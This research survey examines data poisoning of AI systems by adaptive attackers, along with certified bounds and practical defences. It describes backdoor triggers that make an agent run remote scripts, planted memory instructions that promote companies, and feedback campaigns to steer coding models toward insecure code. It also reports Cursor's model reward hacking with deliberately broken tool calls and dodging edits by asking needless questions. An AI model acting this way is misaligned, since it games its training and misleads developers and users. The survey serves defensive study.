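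The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI hasn't said how much of the change in behavior came from the ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and the company's early assessment was that each part may have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

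The case is also little help in estimating how many votes an attacker would need. Sycophancy probably spread because many honest users tended to vote the same way, which a small group of attackers couldn't arrange. Attackers might need fewer votes if they wanted something honest users already tended to reward, such as agreement with a popular false belief.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so an outsider trying to steer the model from one version to the next would have had few chances to see the results.

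### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Cursor's coding model can change several times in a day. Jackson and colleagues call the method "real-time RL", short for reinforcement learning, and each five-hour cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and the company turns these responses into rewards.
2. Cursor calculates how the feedback should change the model's parameters and updates them.
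3. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

Cursor has a technical reason to move quickly. Feedback is most useful when it concerns the version of the model that the company is training. Jackson and colleagues expect that older feedback would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of it.

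The reported gains are modest. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response was 10.3% shorter. Cursor had earlier trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on the suggestions that users accepted and rejected. In September 2025, Cursor reported that a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

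The coding model also learned to exploit mistakes in how Cursor calculated its rewards, which is known as reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, the model has to issue a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a bad score. Training made failures with valid calls less likely but did not penalize broken calls, so broken calls could make up a growing share of its attempts at hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

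Another mistake in the reward led the model to ask needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking users to clarify their requests. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1, and a question scores 0. The model does better by asking whenever its chance of making a good edit is below one half, however clear the request is. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

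An attacker could exploit similar mistakes or give misleading feedback. For example, they could ask for code that connects to a website, accept the model's answer whenever it leaves out a security check, and complain whenever it includes one. A few hours later, they could make the same request to the next checkpoint and see whether insecure answers had become more common. Hillel and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attacker is more likely to succeed with insecure code than with invented facts.

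The volume of other users' data is a serious obstacle for an attacker. Cursor says Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in a two-hour training cycle. An attacker would have to generate about 33,000 requests per cycle to supply just 0.1% of them, assuming Cursor used them all. The attacker might also struggle to see the effect of a single update. If users normally keep 80% of the model's edits, the attacker would need about 7,300 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.28% relative rise in that share. An attacker looking for a bigger change in one narrow behaviour would need far fewer.

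Cursor's system meets the conditions for adaptive poisoning, because outsiders influence the rewards and can soon try the resulting model. Jackson and colleagues don't report any attack, though, and the only exploitation of the rewards they describe is by the model itself.

### Poisoned memories and false web pages

News reports from 2025 and 2026 include confirmed attempts to poison assistants' memories, but they don't appear to include a confirmed case of someone changing a released model by poisoning its user feedback or retraining data.

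Microsoft (2026) found companies planting instructions in the memory of AI assistants to promote themselves. A website has a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores the instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations on other topics.

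Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free tools produce the buttons, so a company needs little technical skill to add one.

Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' memories, but not how many succeeded. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The companies wrote the prompts in advance and couldn't see what a visitor's assistant had stored. They could have tested different wordings on their own accounts, but Microsoft gives no evidence that they did.

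People who plant false web pages can see chatbots repeat their claims within a day, often without any training involved. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, this speed suggests the chatbots found the page by searching the web when someone asked. The journalist could have rewritten the page and tested it again the next day, but he would have been adapting to a search system rather than to a model's training.

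The same explanation probably applies to a false claim in a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) links the claim to coordinated groups that plant misinformation for AI systems to collect, and describes a 46,000-follower Reddit group about data poisoning.

Other activists do try to corrupt training data. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Foundation, a project that tries to trick AI companies' web crawlers into collecting corrupted data. An anonymous source said its members worked for major US AI companies. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing movement with the same aim. It is not publicly known whether any developer has trained a model on this material, or with what effect.

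### Why successful attacks may be missing from the record

Companies publish little about attacks on their training data, because reporting a successful attack could embarrass them and describing a failed one could help the next attacker. The public knows about the Gmail campaigns because Google noticed them and Bursztein chose to write about them, and about Tay's failure because Tay posted in public.

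A successful backdoor could stay hidden much longer. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain a model. They did this so that an agent built from the model would write a command to run a remote script whenever a file path contained "anthropic". Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. In tests with the trigger, the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. If all the prompts were equally vulnerable, it would write the command in about 8% of single attempts. The researchers recorded no false activations in ordinary requests, so a company that tested only those would have missed the backdoor.

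Testing suspicious data separately can also mislead investigators. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating in programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that instruction, much as it had before training. When the researchers mixed the examples with four times as many clean ones, which had a normal instruction, the rate rose to 16%. The clean examples probably taught the model to connect the bad behaviour with the unusual instruction. An investigator who trained a test model on only the suspicious examples might therefore conclude that they were harmless.

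Even when a company finds the data that changed its model, it may not be able to tell why someone supplied it. A user who rejects secure code may be an attacker, or may just want a shorter program. Strange behaviour in the model isn't proof of an attack either. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments during training in simulated sessions, with no live users to mislead it.

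Showing that an attacker adapted is even harder. An investigator would have to match release dates with the attacker's test prompts and the votes that followed. Usually only the provider has all of these records, and an attacker can make them hard to connect by testing the model from one account and voting from another.

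## Certified bounds on the damage an adaptive attacker can do

A certificate is a proof that puts an upper bound on the damage any attacker within stated limits can do, even with methods nobody has thought of yet. With such a bound, a developer doesn't need to catch the attacker or work out whether they adapted. Most certificates assume that the attacker poisons the data once, before training, but some also hold against an attacker who watches the model train.

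### Bounds for data poisoned once

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a developer who discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and adds ε poisoned points for every clean one. For any model θ, define

U(θ) = (average loss on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss on any point the outlier filter accepts)

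Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on all the data, so the trained model's total loss is at most U(θ) for every θ. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest bound. Suppose some spam filter has an average loss of 0.04 on clean email and a loss of at most 0.2 on any acceptable email. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can't push the trained filter's average loss on the clean email above 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10.

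With an outlier filter that knew the true centre of each class, the certified error rate was at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish, both at ε = 0.3. None of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack because they contain many irrelevant words that an attacker can use. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The certificates are approximate because they assume that training data resembles test data and that the filter discards little useful clean data.

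A real developer has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for this, an attacker could shift the centres and raise the error on the digits to 40%. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) instead assumes the developer has a clean dataset for building the filter. It shows that for some combinations of filter and target model, an online attacker cannot reach the target, however many points they send. For others, the number of points they need grows only logarithmically with the precision they want.

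Voting gives a bound without an outlier filter. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each example to a group based only on its contents. They train one model on each group and let the models vote. Adding or removing an example changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. If 70 of 100 models call an email spam and 30 call it wanted, up to 19 additions or removals cannot change the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

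On handwritten digits, this method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, it did so against only nine, less than 0.02% of the training set. Each model is trained only on its own group's data, so voting works best for tasks that a model can learn from few examples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the voting models learn from as little data as possible.

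### Tracking every model an attacker could produce

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) bounds the damage without changing how the developer trains the model. For each parameter, the method keeps an interval that contains every value an attacker could have given it so far. At each step, it computes the smallest and largest updates that any model within these intervals and any permitted poison could produce, and uses them to adjust the intervals. If every model within the final intervals gives the same answer to a question, no permitted attack can change that answer.

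The calculation usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the intervals can grow far too wide. Suppose the running average from earlier sections learns from batches of twenty values between −3 and 3, and the attacker can replace one value in each batch. The attacker can shift the batch average by at most 6/20 = 0.3, and therefore can never shift the estimate by more than 0.3. But the general recipe gives a limit of

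0.3 × (1.1^t − 1)

after t steps, or about 0.5 after ten steps and 35 after fifty. The recipe bounds the estimate and its next update separately, so it misses the fact that a high estimate gets a stronger pull back down.

Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need large batches and short training runs to get useful guarantees. In one test, they trained an existing retinal scan classifier to recognize a new disease, with 3,000 scans of that disease in each batch of 6,000. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original classifier's until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, voting gave a better guarantee than their method at every attack size, but it needed 3,000 models.

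*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for an exact answer rather than an outer bound, for the same kind of unmodified training. Such exact calculations can become extremely slow as networks grow.

### Which bounds hold against an attacker who watches

In the running-average example with randomly timed poison, no static attack can raise the long-run squared error above about 0.095, so that number is a valid certificate against static attackers. But an attacker who watches the estimate can raise the error to about 0.11.

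The static bound fails because it averages over honest data that a static attacker can't see in advance. An attacker who watches training sees some of that data before choosing the next value. A bound that covers every possible dataset separately still holds, because whatever the attacker saw, the data they end up sending is one of those datasets.

Levine and Feizi's theorem holds even if a spammer has tested a hundred earlier filters, as long as the spammer's changes to the data stay within the limit. Their method uses a fixed hash function, sorts the data and fixes the random seeds, so the same data always produces the same models. The bound from Steinhardt and colleagues also holds against such an attacker if the outlier filter is fixed and the developer retrains from scratch on all the data. Sosnin and colleagues allow the attacker to adapt during training, and their intervals cover every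 model the attacker could have produced. Their limit applies to each batch, so the attacker can keep adding poison throughout training.

Bose and colleagues are too pessimistic when they describe all earlier certificates, including these, as covering only static or backdoor attackers, but their description is true of some methods that rely on chance. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) contrasts the fixed groups of Levine and Feizi with bagging, which trains models on random subsets and gives probabilistic guarantees. Those guarantees would no longer apply if an attacker could choose the poison after seeing which examples the developer had drawn.

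The bounds that still hold against an adaptive attacker also assume that honest data stay the same whatever the attacker does. This assumption fails when users correct or vote on what the current model shows them. A few poisoned emails could then indirectly change thousands of honest examples, each of which counts towards the limit on how many examples the attacker can change.

### Limiting when the poison arrives

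An attacker who can keep voting will eventually exceed any fixed limit on the number of poisoned examples. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) instead limit the attacker's time, measured by how long ago the attack began (its earliness) and how long it lasted (its duration). The attacker can add or remove any number of examples while active, but can't forge the dates on which the developer received them.

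The defence trains a new model each month on recent data, and the latest 24 models vote. If each model uses one month of data, an attack that began eleven months ago can affect at most eleven models, so an email that all 24 would otherwise classify as spam still gets at least 13 votes for spam. If each model uses three months of data, an attack lasting six months can affect eight models, because poison from the last month is also in the training data of the next two models.

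Wang and Feizi tested this on HuffPost news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models sorted into 41 categories. With one month of data per model and 24 votes, a sizable share of predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The baseline accuracy was only 54%, so the certificates often covered answers that were uncertain even without an attack.

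The theorems cover every dataset that an attacker could produce within the time limit, so they hold against an attacker who watches each monthly release. The limit on earliness also covers changes in honest users' data caused by their reactions to the model, because it treats all data since the attack began as potentially corrupted. The limit on duration doesn't fully cover these changes, because users may still be reacting to a poisoned filter months after the attacker has stopped.

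However, a voting system that resists eleven months of poisoned data also resists legitimate change for as long. If only models trained after a new kind of spam appeared recognised it, the filter could take about a year to start blocking it. Training on older data can also reduce accuracy. A model trained on the latest month classified 59% of world news headlines correctly, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest twelve months.

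### The attacker's long-run problem as a linear program

Bose and colleagues bound the long-run average damage from an attacker who sees the whole course of training and supplies each example with probability ε. The attacker wants to maximize this average of ℓ(θ), the damage when the model's parameters are θ.

We can search through the long-run patterns that strategies produce instead of the strategies themselves. A pattern records how often the model is at each θ, and how often the attacker responds to that θ with each poisoned example z. The average damage is a weighted sum of these frequencies. A pattern is possible only if the update rule leaves the overall distribution of models unchanged, because otherwise it couldn't persist. This condition fixes the values of other weighted sums of the same frequencies, so maximizing the average damage is a linear program. But θ and z can take infinitely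 many values, so the program has infinitely many unknowns.

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions give upper bounds on the first. Here, the dual requires a function λ that assigns a score to every possible model. For any λ, the attacker's long-run average damage is at most

B = sup over θ and z of { E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ) }

Here θ′ is the model after the next update, E averages over whether the attacker can act and over the honest data, and "sup" means the highest value the expression can approach. A useful λ gives high scores to models from which the attacker can do a lot of damage later.

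Adding up the steps shows why this works. By the definition of B, the damage at each step satisfies

ℓ(θ) ≤ B + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)]

Summed over T steps, the λ terms cancel except for the first and the last. If λ is never negative, the expected total damage is therefore at most TB plus the starting model's score. Dividing by T gives an average of at most B plus a term that shrinks to zero as T grows. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker chose each example, so it covers an attacker who remembers the model's entire history.

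A badly chosen λ still gives a valid bound, though it may be too loose to be useful. Under a technical condition called strong duality, the best λ gives a bound equal to the damage done by the most damaging attack.

### Calculating the certificate for one number

In the running-average example, the update is θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z and the damage is θ². Honest values of z have mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker supplies 5% of values, choosing each v between −3 and 3. We can use λ(θ) = aθ², where a is a positive number we choose.

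1. The average of z is 0.05v and the average of z² is 0.95 + 0.05v². Squaring the update rule gives

   E[θ′²] = 0.81θ² + 0.009θv + 0.0095 + 0.0005v²

2. The expression inside the bound, aE[θ′²] + θ² − aθ², becomes

   −(0.19a − 1)θ² + 0.009aθv + 0.0095a + 0.0005av²

3. The attacker's best choice is v = 3 when θ is positive and v = −3 when it is negative. This leaves

   −(0.19a − 1)θ² + 0.027a|θ| + 0.014a

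4. If a is above 1/0.19, or about 5.26, this expression is highest at |θ| = 0.0135a/(0.19a − 1). Its value there is the certificate:

   B = (0.0135a)²/(0.19a − 1) + 0.014a

5. At a = 6.6, the first term is about 0.031 and the second about 0.092, so B ≈ 0.124.

Other values of a give weaker bounds, such as 0.20 at a = 5.5 and 0.16 at a = 10.

The attacker described earlier, who watches the model train, does about 17% better than the best static attack. The certificate shows that no attacker who watches training can do more than about 30% better.

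The remaining gap between 0.11 and 0.124 comes from the simple choice of λ. The bound of 0.124 is what the error would be if the estimate always stayed about 0.35 away from the truth. But honest data keeps moving the estimate, and the attacker can do less damage when the estimate is close to zero. A more flexible λ could take this into account.

### Trading accuracy against the certificate

A developer can use the certificate to choose a learner's settings before anyone attacks it. Bose and colleagues minimize

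(average loss without an attack) + κ × (certificate)

where κ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for robustness. They don't assume that the developer knows the future data, so they average this quantity over several similar tasks. To choose settings for telling 1s from 7s, for example, they use pairs such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8.

The settings are the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, which here pulls the parameters towards zero. With regularisation strength σ, the norm of the parameter vector can't exceed 1/σ if it starts below that. The limit is about 17 at σ = 0.06 and about 333 at σ = 0.003. Stronger regularisation limits how far an attacker can move the parameters, but it may prevent the model from fitting honest data well.

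Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also helps in the running-average example, where the certificate falls from 0.124 to about 0.035. The best static attack then reaches about 0.029, so watching the learner can increase the error by at most 19%. But after a real change in the honest average, the learner takes 69 steps to close half the gap, compared with 7 before. Bose and colleagues measure accuracy after the learner has settled on unchanging data, so their formula doesn't account for this delay.

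### Experiments with the certificates

In their first experiment, Bose and colleagues estimated a 20-dimensional average and added random noise to each update as a defence. They designed the noise using ten simulated datasets and tested it on fifty more. They report that noise tailored to the problem led to much lower error under attack than using no defence.

Their formula doesn't explain this improvement. Added noise can only increase the certificate in the formula, so a developer minimizing it would add none. Noise doesn't help with the running average either, because it increases the squared error without weakening the attacker's pull. The printed formula also has a sign error that makes its conditions impossible to satisfy. The general theorem doesn't depend on either of these details.

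The second experiment used pairs of classes from two sets of simple images and from CIFAR-10. A pretrained network with fixed parameters turned each image into features, which the researchers reduced to 30 numbers. A linear classifier then learned from these numbers one example at a time. The researchers calculated certificates for poisoning rates from 1% to 5% and tried three attacks. In two of them, the attacker saw the classifier's current parameters and adjusted each poisoned example to increase the damage. In the third, the attacker flipped labels. None of the attacks did more damage than the certified bound.

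That is a useful check, but the attackers didn't plan far ahead, and short-sighted attackers did poorly in other experiments on online learners. If the damage is well below the certified bound, either the attack is weak or the bound is loose.

The third experiment is the closest to training a chatbot from feedback. It uses HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers with human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Bose and colleagues trained a linear reward model on text features from BERT, an older language model whose parameters stayed fixed. Poorly chosen settings gave worse certificates and left the reward model more vulnerable to the attacks the researchers tried.

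They didn't train a chatbot with this reward model. A certificate for average error on typical answers would be weak evidence about what a chatbot learns from the reward model, because training favours whatever the reward model scores highly. A few badly overrated answers could affect the chatbot a great deal even if the average error were small.

### What an attacker can do outside the guarantee

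The certificate from Bose and colleagues, like Hu and Duan's convergence guarantees for continual learning, applies to the long run. It does limit how often large errors can occur. In the running-average example, the squared error can exceed ten times the certificate at most a tenth of the time. But a spammer who wants to get one fraud email through may need only one moment when the filter performs badly, and can find it by testing the filter.

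The assumption that the poison arrives at random times is even more important. Suppose an attacker controls 5% of the values and, without watching the model, saves them up and sends 50 in a row every 1,000 steps. If all 50 are +3, the estimate moves almost to 3, where the squared error is about 9, more than 70 times the certificate. Averaged over all 1,000 steps, the squared error is still about 0.42, more than three times the certificate.

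The assumption that poison arrives at random times doesn't fit coordinated campaigns, such as the 4chan campaign against Tay or the mass reports to Gmail. A provider could make the assumption more realistic by holding users' feedback in a large pool and drawing from it at random, though a big enough burst would still raise the share of poison in the pool.

The calculations also require the developer to know roughly what honest data looks like and to specify what counts as damage, so a certificate for average error doesn't cover backdoors. The theorem applies to any update rule, but Bose and colleagues find a practical way to calculate the bound only for averages and linear models. For a deep network, finding the worst θ and z would be very hard.

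### Privacy as protection against poison

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing much about any one person's data. It adds randomness to training so that changing one example hardly affects the probability of any result. With a privacy parameter α, the change can multiply that probability by at most e^α.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) points out that differential privacy also limits an attacker. If α is the privacy parameter, with smaller values giving stronger privacy, changing k training examples can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^(kα). Suppose a clean training run has a 1% chance of producing a filter that lets a certain fraud email through. At α = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, but with 47 the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the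 attacker. At α = 1, five examples are enough to do this. In the paper's experiments, attacks succeeded once the attacker could change enough examples, though privacy protected the learners better than the theory predicted.

Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the random noise that the developer adds, but an attacker who sees each new version of a model may be able to infer some of it. Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman (2026), in *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, give a simple example of how much an attacker can gain by watching. A program publishes a long random code and reveals all its private data only if someone sends the code back. Data fixed in advance will almost certainly never contain the code, but an attacker who sees the code can copy it. A filter that accepted all email after receiving its own published code would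 have the same flaw, but the flaw would expose it to poisoning rather than leak private data.

According to Bun and colleagues, earlier work proved that this can't happen under pure differential privacy, the strict version in which the factor e^α always applies. The program above satisfies only the approximate version, which allows a tiny probability of failure. But even a pure guarantee can reduce accuracy. Bun and colleagues construct a task in which the program must keep giving answers that resemble a secret but don't resemble the incoming data. If the data is fixed in advance, one noisy copy of the secret can be the answer for a very long time. An attacker who watches can send each answer back as data, which forces the program to give a new answer and reveal a little more of the secret each time.

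Developers can avoid the problem by using a guarantee that allows for such attackers. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) defines one in which the attacker chooses each input after seeing all earlier outputs. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) describes a training method with such a guarantee, which covers an attacker who sees the model's parameters at every step.

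By Ma and colleagues' reasoning, a guarantee like this also limits the damage a few adaptively chosen poisoned examples can do. Unlike voting, it holds even when honest data depends on the model's earlier outputs, as it does when users rate a chatbot's answers. But the bound on the damage grows exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, so it soon becomes useless against an attacker with many accounts.

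More careful calculations can improve these limits. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets better poisoning certificates from a standard private training method than earlier work did. It also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker changes both the training data and the input at test time, as does *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026). *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the interval method of Sosnin and colleagues to privacy and to unlearning (removing the influence of particular training examples).

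### Certificates for language models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extension of Bose and colleagues' framework to deep networks or a full cycle of training from feedback. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how much false preference data an attacker needs to teach a chosen behaviour, and notes that a strong theory of robustness for this kind of training "remains elusive". *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) certifies both an agent's total reward and its individual actions, but the agent learns from a fixed log instead of continuing to learn while in use.

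Voting has come closest to practical use with language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trains models on separate parts of the data and combines their outputs. In one of its examples, an agent proposes to transfer money to a client, and a certificate could help the user decide whether to allow the payment. In tests, the method cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Running several language models for every answer is slow, so the paper also tests fine-tuning only part of each model, which makes answers much faster but weakens the guarantee.

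A provider could try to extend this method to repeated rounds of feedback by permanently assigning each user to one group. An attacker with one account could then directly affect only one model, however many votes they cast and however closely they watched. But if all users voted on the combined answer, a poisoned model could change that answer and so influence honest votes in every other group. To keep the groups separate, each user would have to see and rate answers only from their own group's model. The certificate would then protect the combined answer, but not the answers shown to the users who vote.

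## Practical defences and how they hold up when the attacker adapts

Without a useful certificate for large models, developers must rely on defences that make poisoning harder but don't guarantee protection. An email provider could discard suspicious messages before training, limit how much one night's mail can change the filter, or test each new filter and restore the old one if the new one does worse. All of these measures also affect honest data, and a spammer who tests every release may learn how to get around them.

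### Filtering the training data

An outlier filter scores how unusual each example is and discards those with the highest scores. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters, including one that measured an example's distance from the centre of its class and another that measured its distance from its nearest neighbours. Each filter discarded 5% of the data and the attacker added only 3%, so some honest data was always lost.

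The filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. The researchers then designed new attacks to get past the filters. Poison in a tight cluster passes a filter that checks for near neighbours, and an attacker can calculate which points a distance filter will accept. With 3% poison, these attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, though they had almost no effect on telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker was static and did not watch the model train, so knowing about the defences was enough to defeat them.

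An attacker who doesn't know the filter's cut-off could search for it. If the cut-off lies between 0 and 1 on a suspicion scale, the attacker can halve the range with each release and locate it to within 0.001 after ten releases. But this works only if the attacker can calculate the suspicion score and tell from each release whether the poison got through, which is hard when the attacker controls only a small share of the data.

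Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, tested a filter for online learning. The learner skips any example if the current model gives its label a probability below a threshold, here 0.1. The attacker supplied about 10% of the data and tried to make a classifier confuse handwritten 6s and 9s. The attack raised this error from 12% to 25% without the filter and had no effect with it. The filter didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

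However, the digits never changed during the experiment. When data does change, as in spam filtering, skipping every surprising label would also skip the first correct reports of a new kind of spam. The attacker also didn't try to evade the defence. In this type of classifier, the amount an example moves the parameters is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives its label. Poison with p just above 0.1 therefore has about 90% of the greatest possible effect for an input of the same size. An attacker who can see the current model could look for such examples, although they would have to be inputs that are already somewhat ambiguous to the model.

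### Filters for text and human ratings

Poisoned text can look more ordinary than clean text. A common filter removes passages with high perplexity, meaning those a language model predicts poorly. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones, so the filter would have removed mostly clean data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a threshold that removed 15% of the poison also removed 18% of the clean examples.

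More elaborate filters haven't done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality, using 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most of the set-ups found no poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried eleven defences that act on the data, and none worked reliably even when the defender knew about the attack. Audits of the finished model sometimes caught it.

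Human ratings give a filter even less to examine, because a dishonest vote can be between two normal answers. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tests detectors on poisoned ratings for image generators. When allowed to flag 5% of clean pairs, the best detector caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 1% poison, that detector would remove 86 poisoned pairs and 4,950 clean ones.

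Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify the poison. They discard the pairs that would do the most damage if someone had reversed them. In a simplified version of DPO, reversing a pair changes its pull on the parameters by

βv

where v is the difference between the two answers' features and β is a training setting. This doesn't depend on the current parameters, so the developer can rank the pairs before training starts. But so can the attacker, who doesn't need to watch the model to find the labels with the strongest pull.

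The defence, which discards preference pairs, was tested with 30% of 160,000 preferences reversed. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the strongest pull on the model, discarding 30% of the data cut the model's divergence from a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. The defence helped much less when the attacker chose labels to reach a particular target. In that case, a penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a divergence of 0.130, and discarding pairs as well reduced it only to 0.118. At lower poisoning rates, the defence can distort the model more than the attack does.

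Removing unreliable raters can change what a model learns about harm even if nobody is attacking. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, for 18.6% of prompts, excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether an answer was harmful. These reversals may have made the labels better or worse.

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the developer can score answers with a fixed rule. Sanderson and colleagues point out that an attacker then has no outside ratings to corrupt.

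### Limits on accounts

A provider can also restrict who votes and how often. The best evidence comes from studies of Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and their votes determine a ranking. The votes in these studies don't train a model, but a provider that trains on votes also has to tell honest voters from dishonest ones.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with the site's developers, simulated an attacker who can usually recognise a chosen model from its answers. Moving one model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 requests, because the site rarely picked that model for a comparison. If each account could make only 100 requests a day, the attacker would need about 69 accounts for a month. Logins and bot checks make those accounts more expensive, but they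 also inconvenience honest users.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) shows how such checks can fail when attackers adapt. Suspending accounts that repeatedly cast the same vote removed 80% of the benefit of a simple attack, but the attacker could avoid suspension by voting randomly whenever their model wasn't involved. A statistical test caught the random voters by comparing their votes with normal ones. But when attackers using a stronger method cast about 20% of their votes in line with the public ranking, the test's detection accuracy fell to 20%, and the attackers lost less than 15% of their gain.

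*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a hidden test of honesty in which users compare answers from two models, one known to be better. This should identify careless voters, but an attacker who wants to change the model's answers on just one subject could vote honestly on everything else and keep a good record.

### Checks on an agent's memory

*MemPoison* compares twelve defences for agents with memories, using ten language models. Without a defence, poisoned memories produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in 63% of cases. Having a language model judge each memory before the agent stored it reduced this to 18%, and a combination of defences reduced it to 11%. The combination lowered accuracy on clean tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%. A standard perplexity filter left the attack's success rate at 59% and cut clean accuracy to 61%. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so these figures don't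 show how well the defences would work against someone who adjusted the poison after each failure.

False statements are harder to screen out than hidden instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added false statements with no hidden instructions to an agent's memory. They made up 1.2% of the memory and reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. The screening system caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test but refused none of the 360 false statements. To recognise that a user has 20 playlists, not 15, the system would need a source of information besides the text. The defences in the *MemPoison* comparison may have done better partly because many of its attacks contain instructions or preferences.

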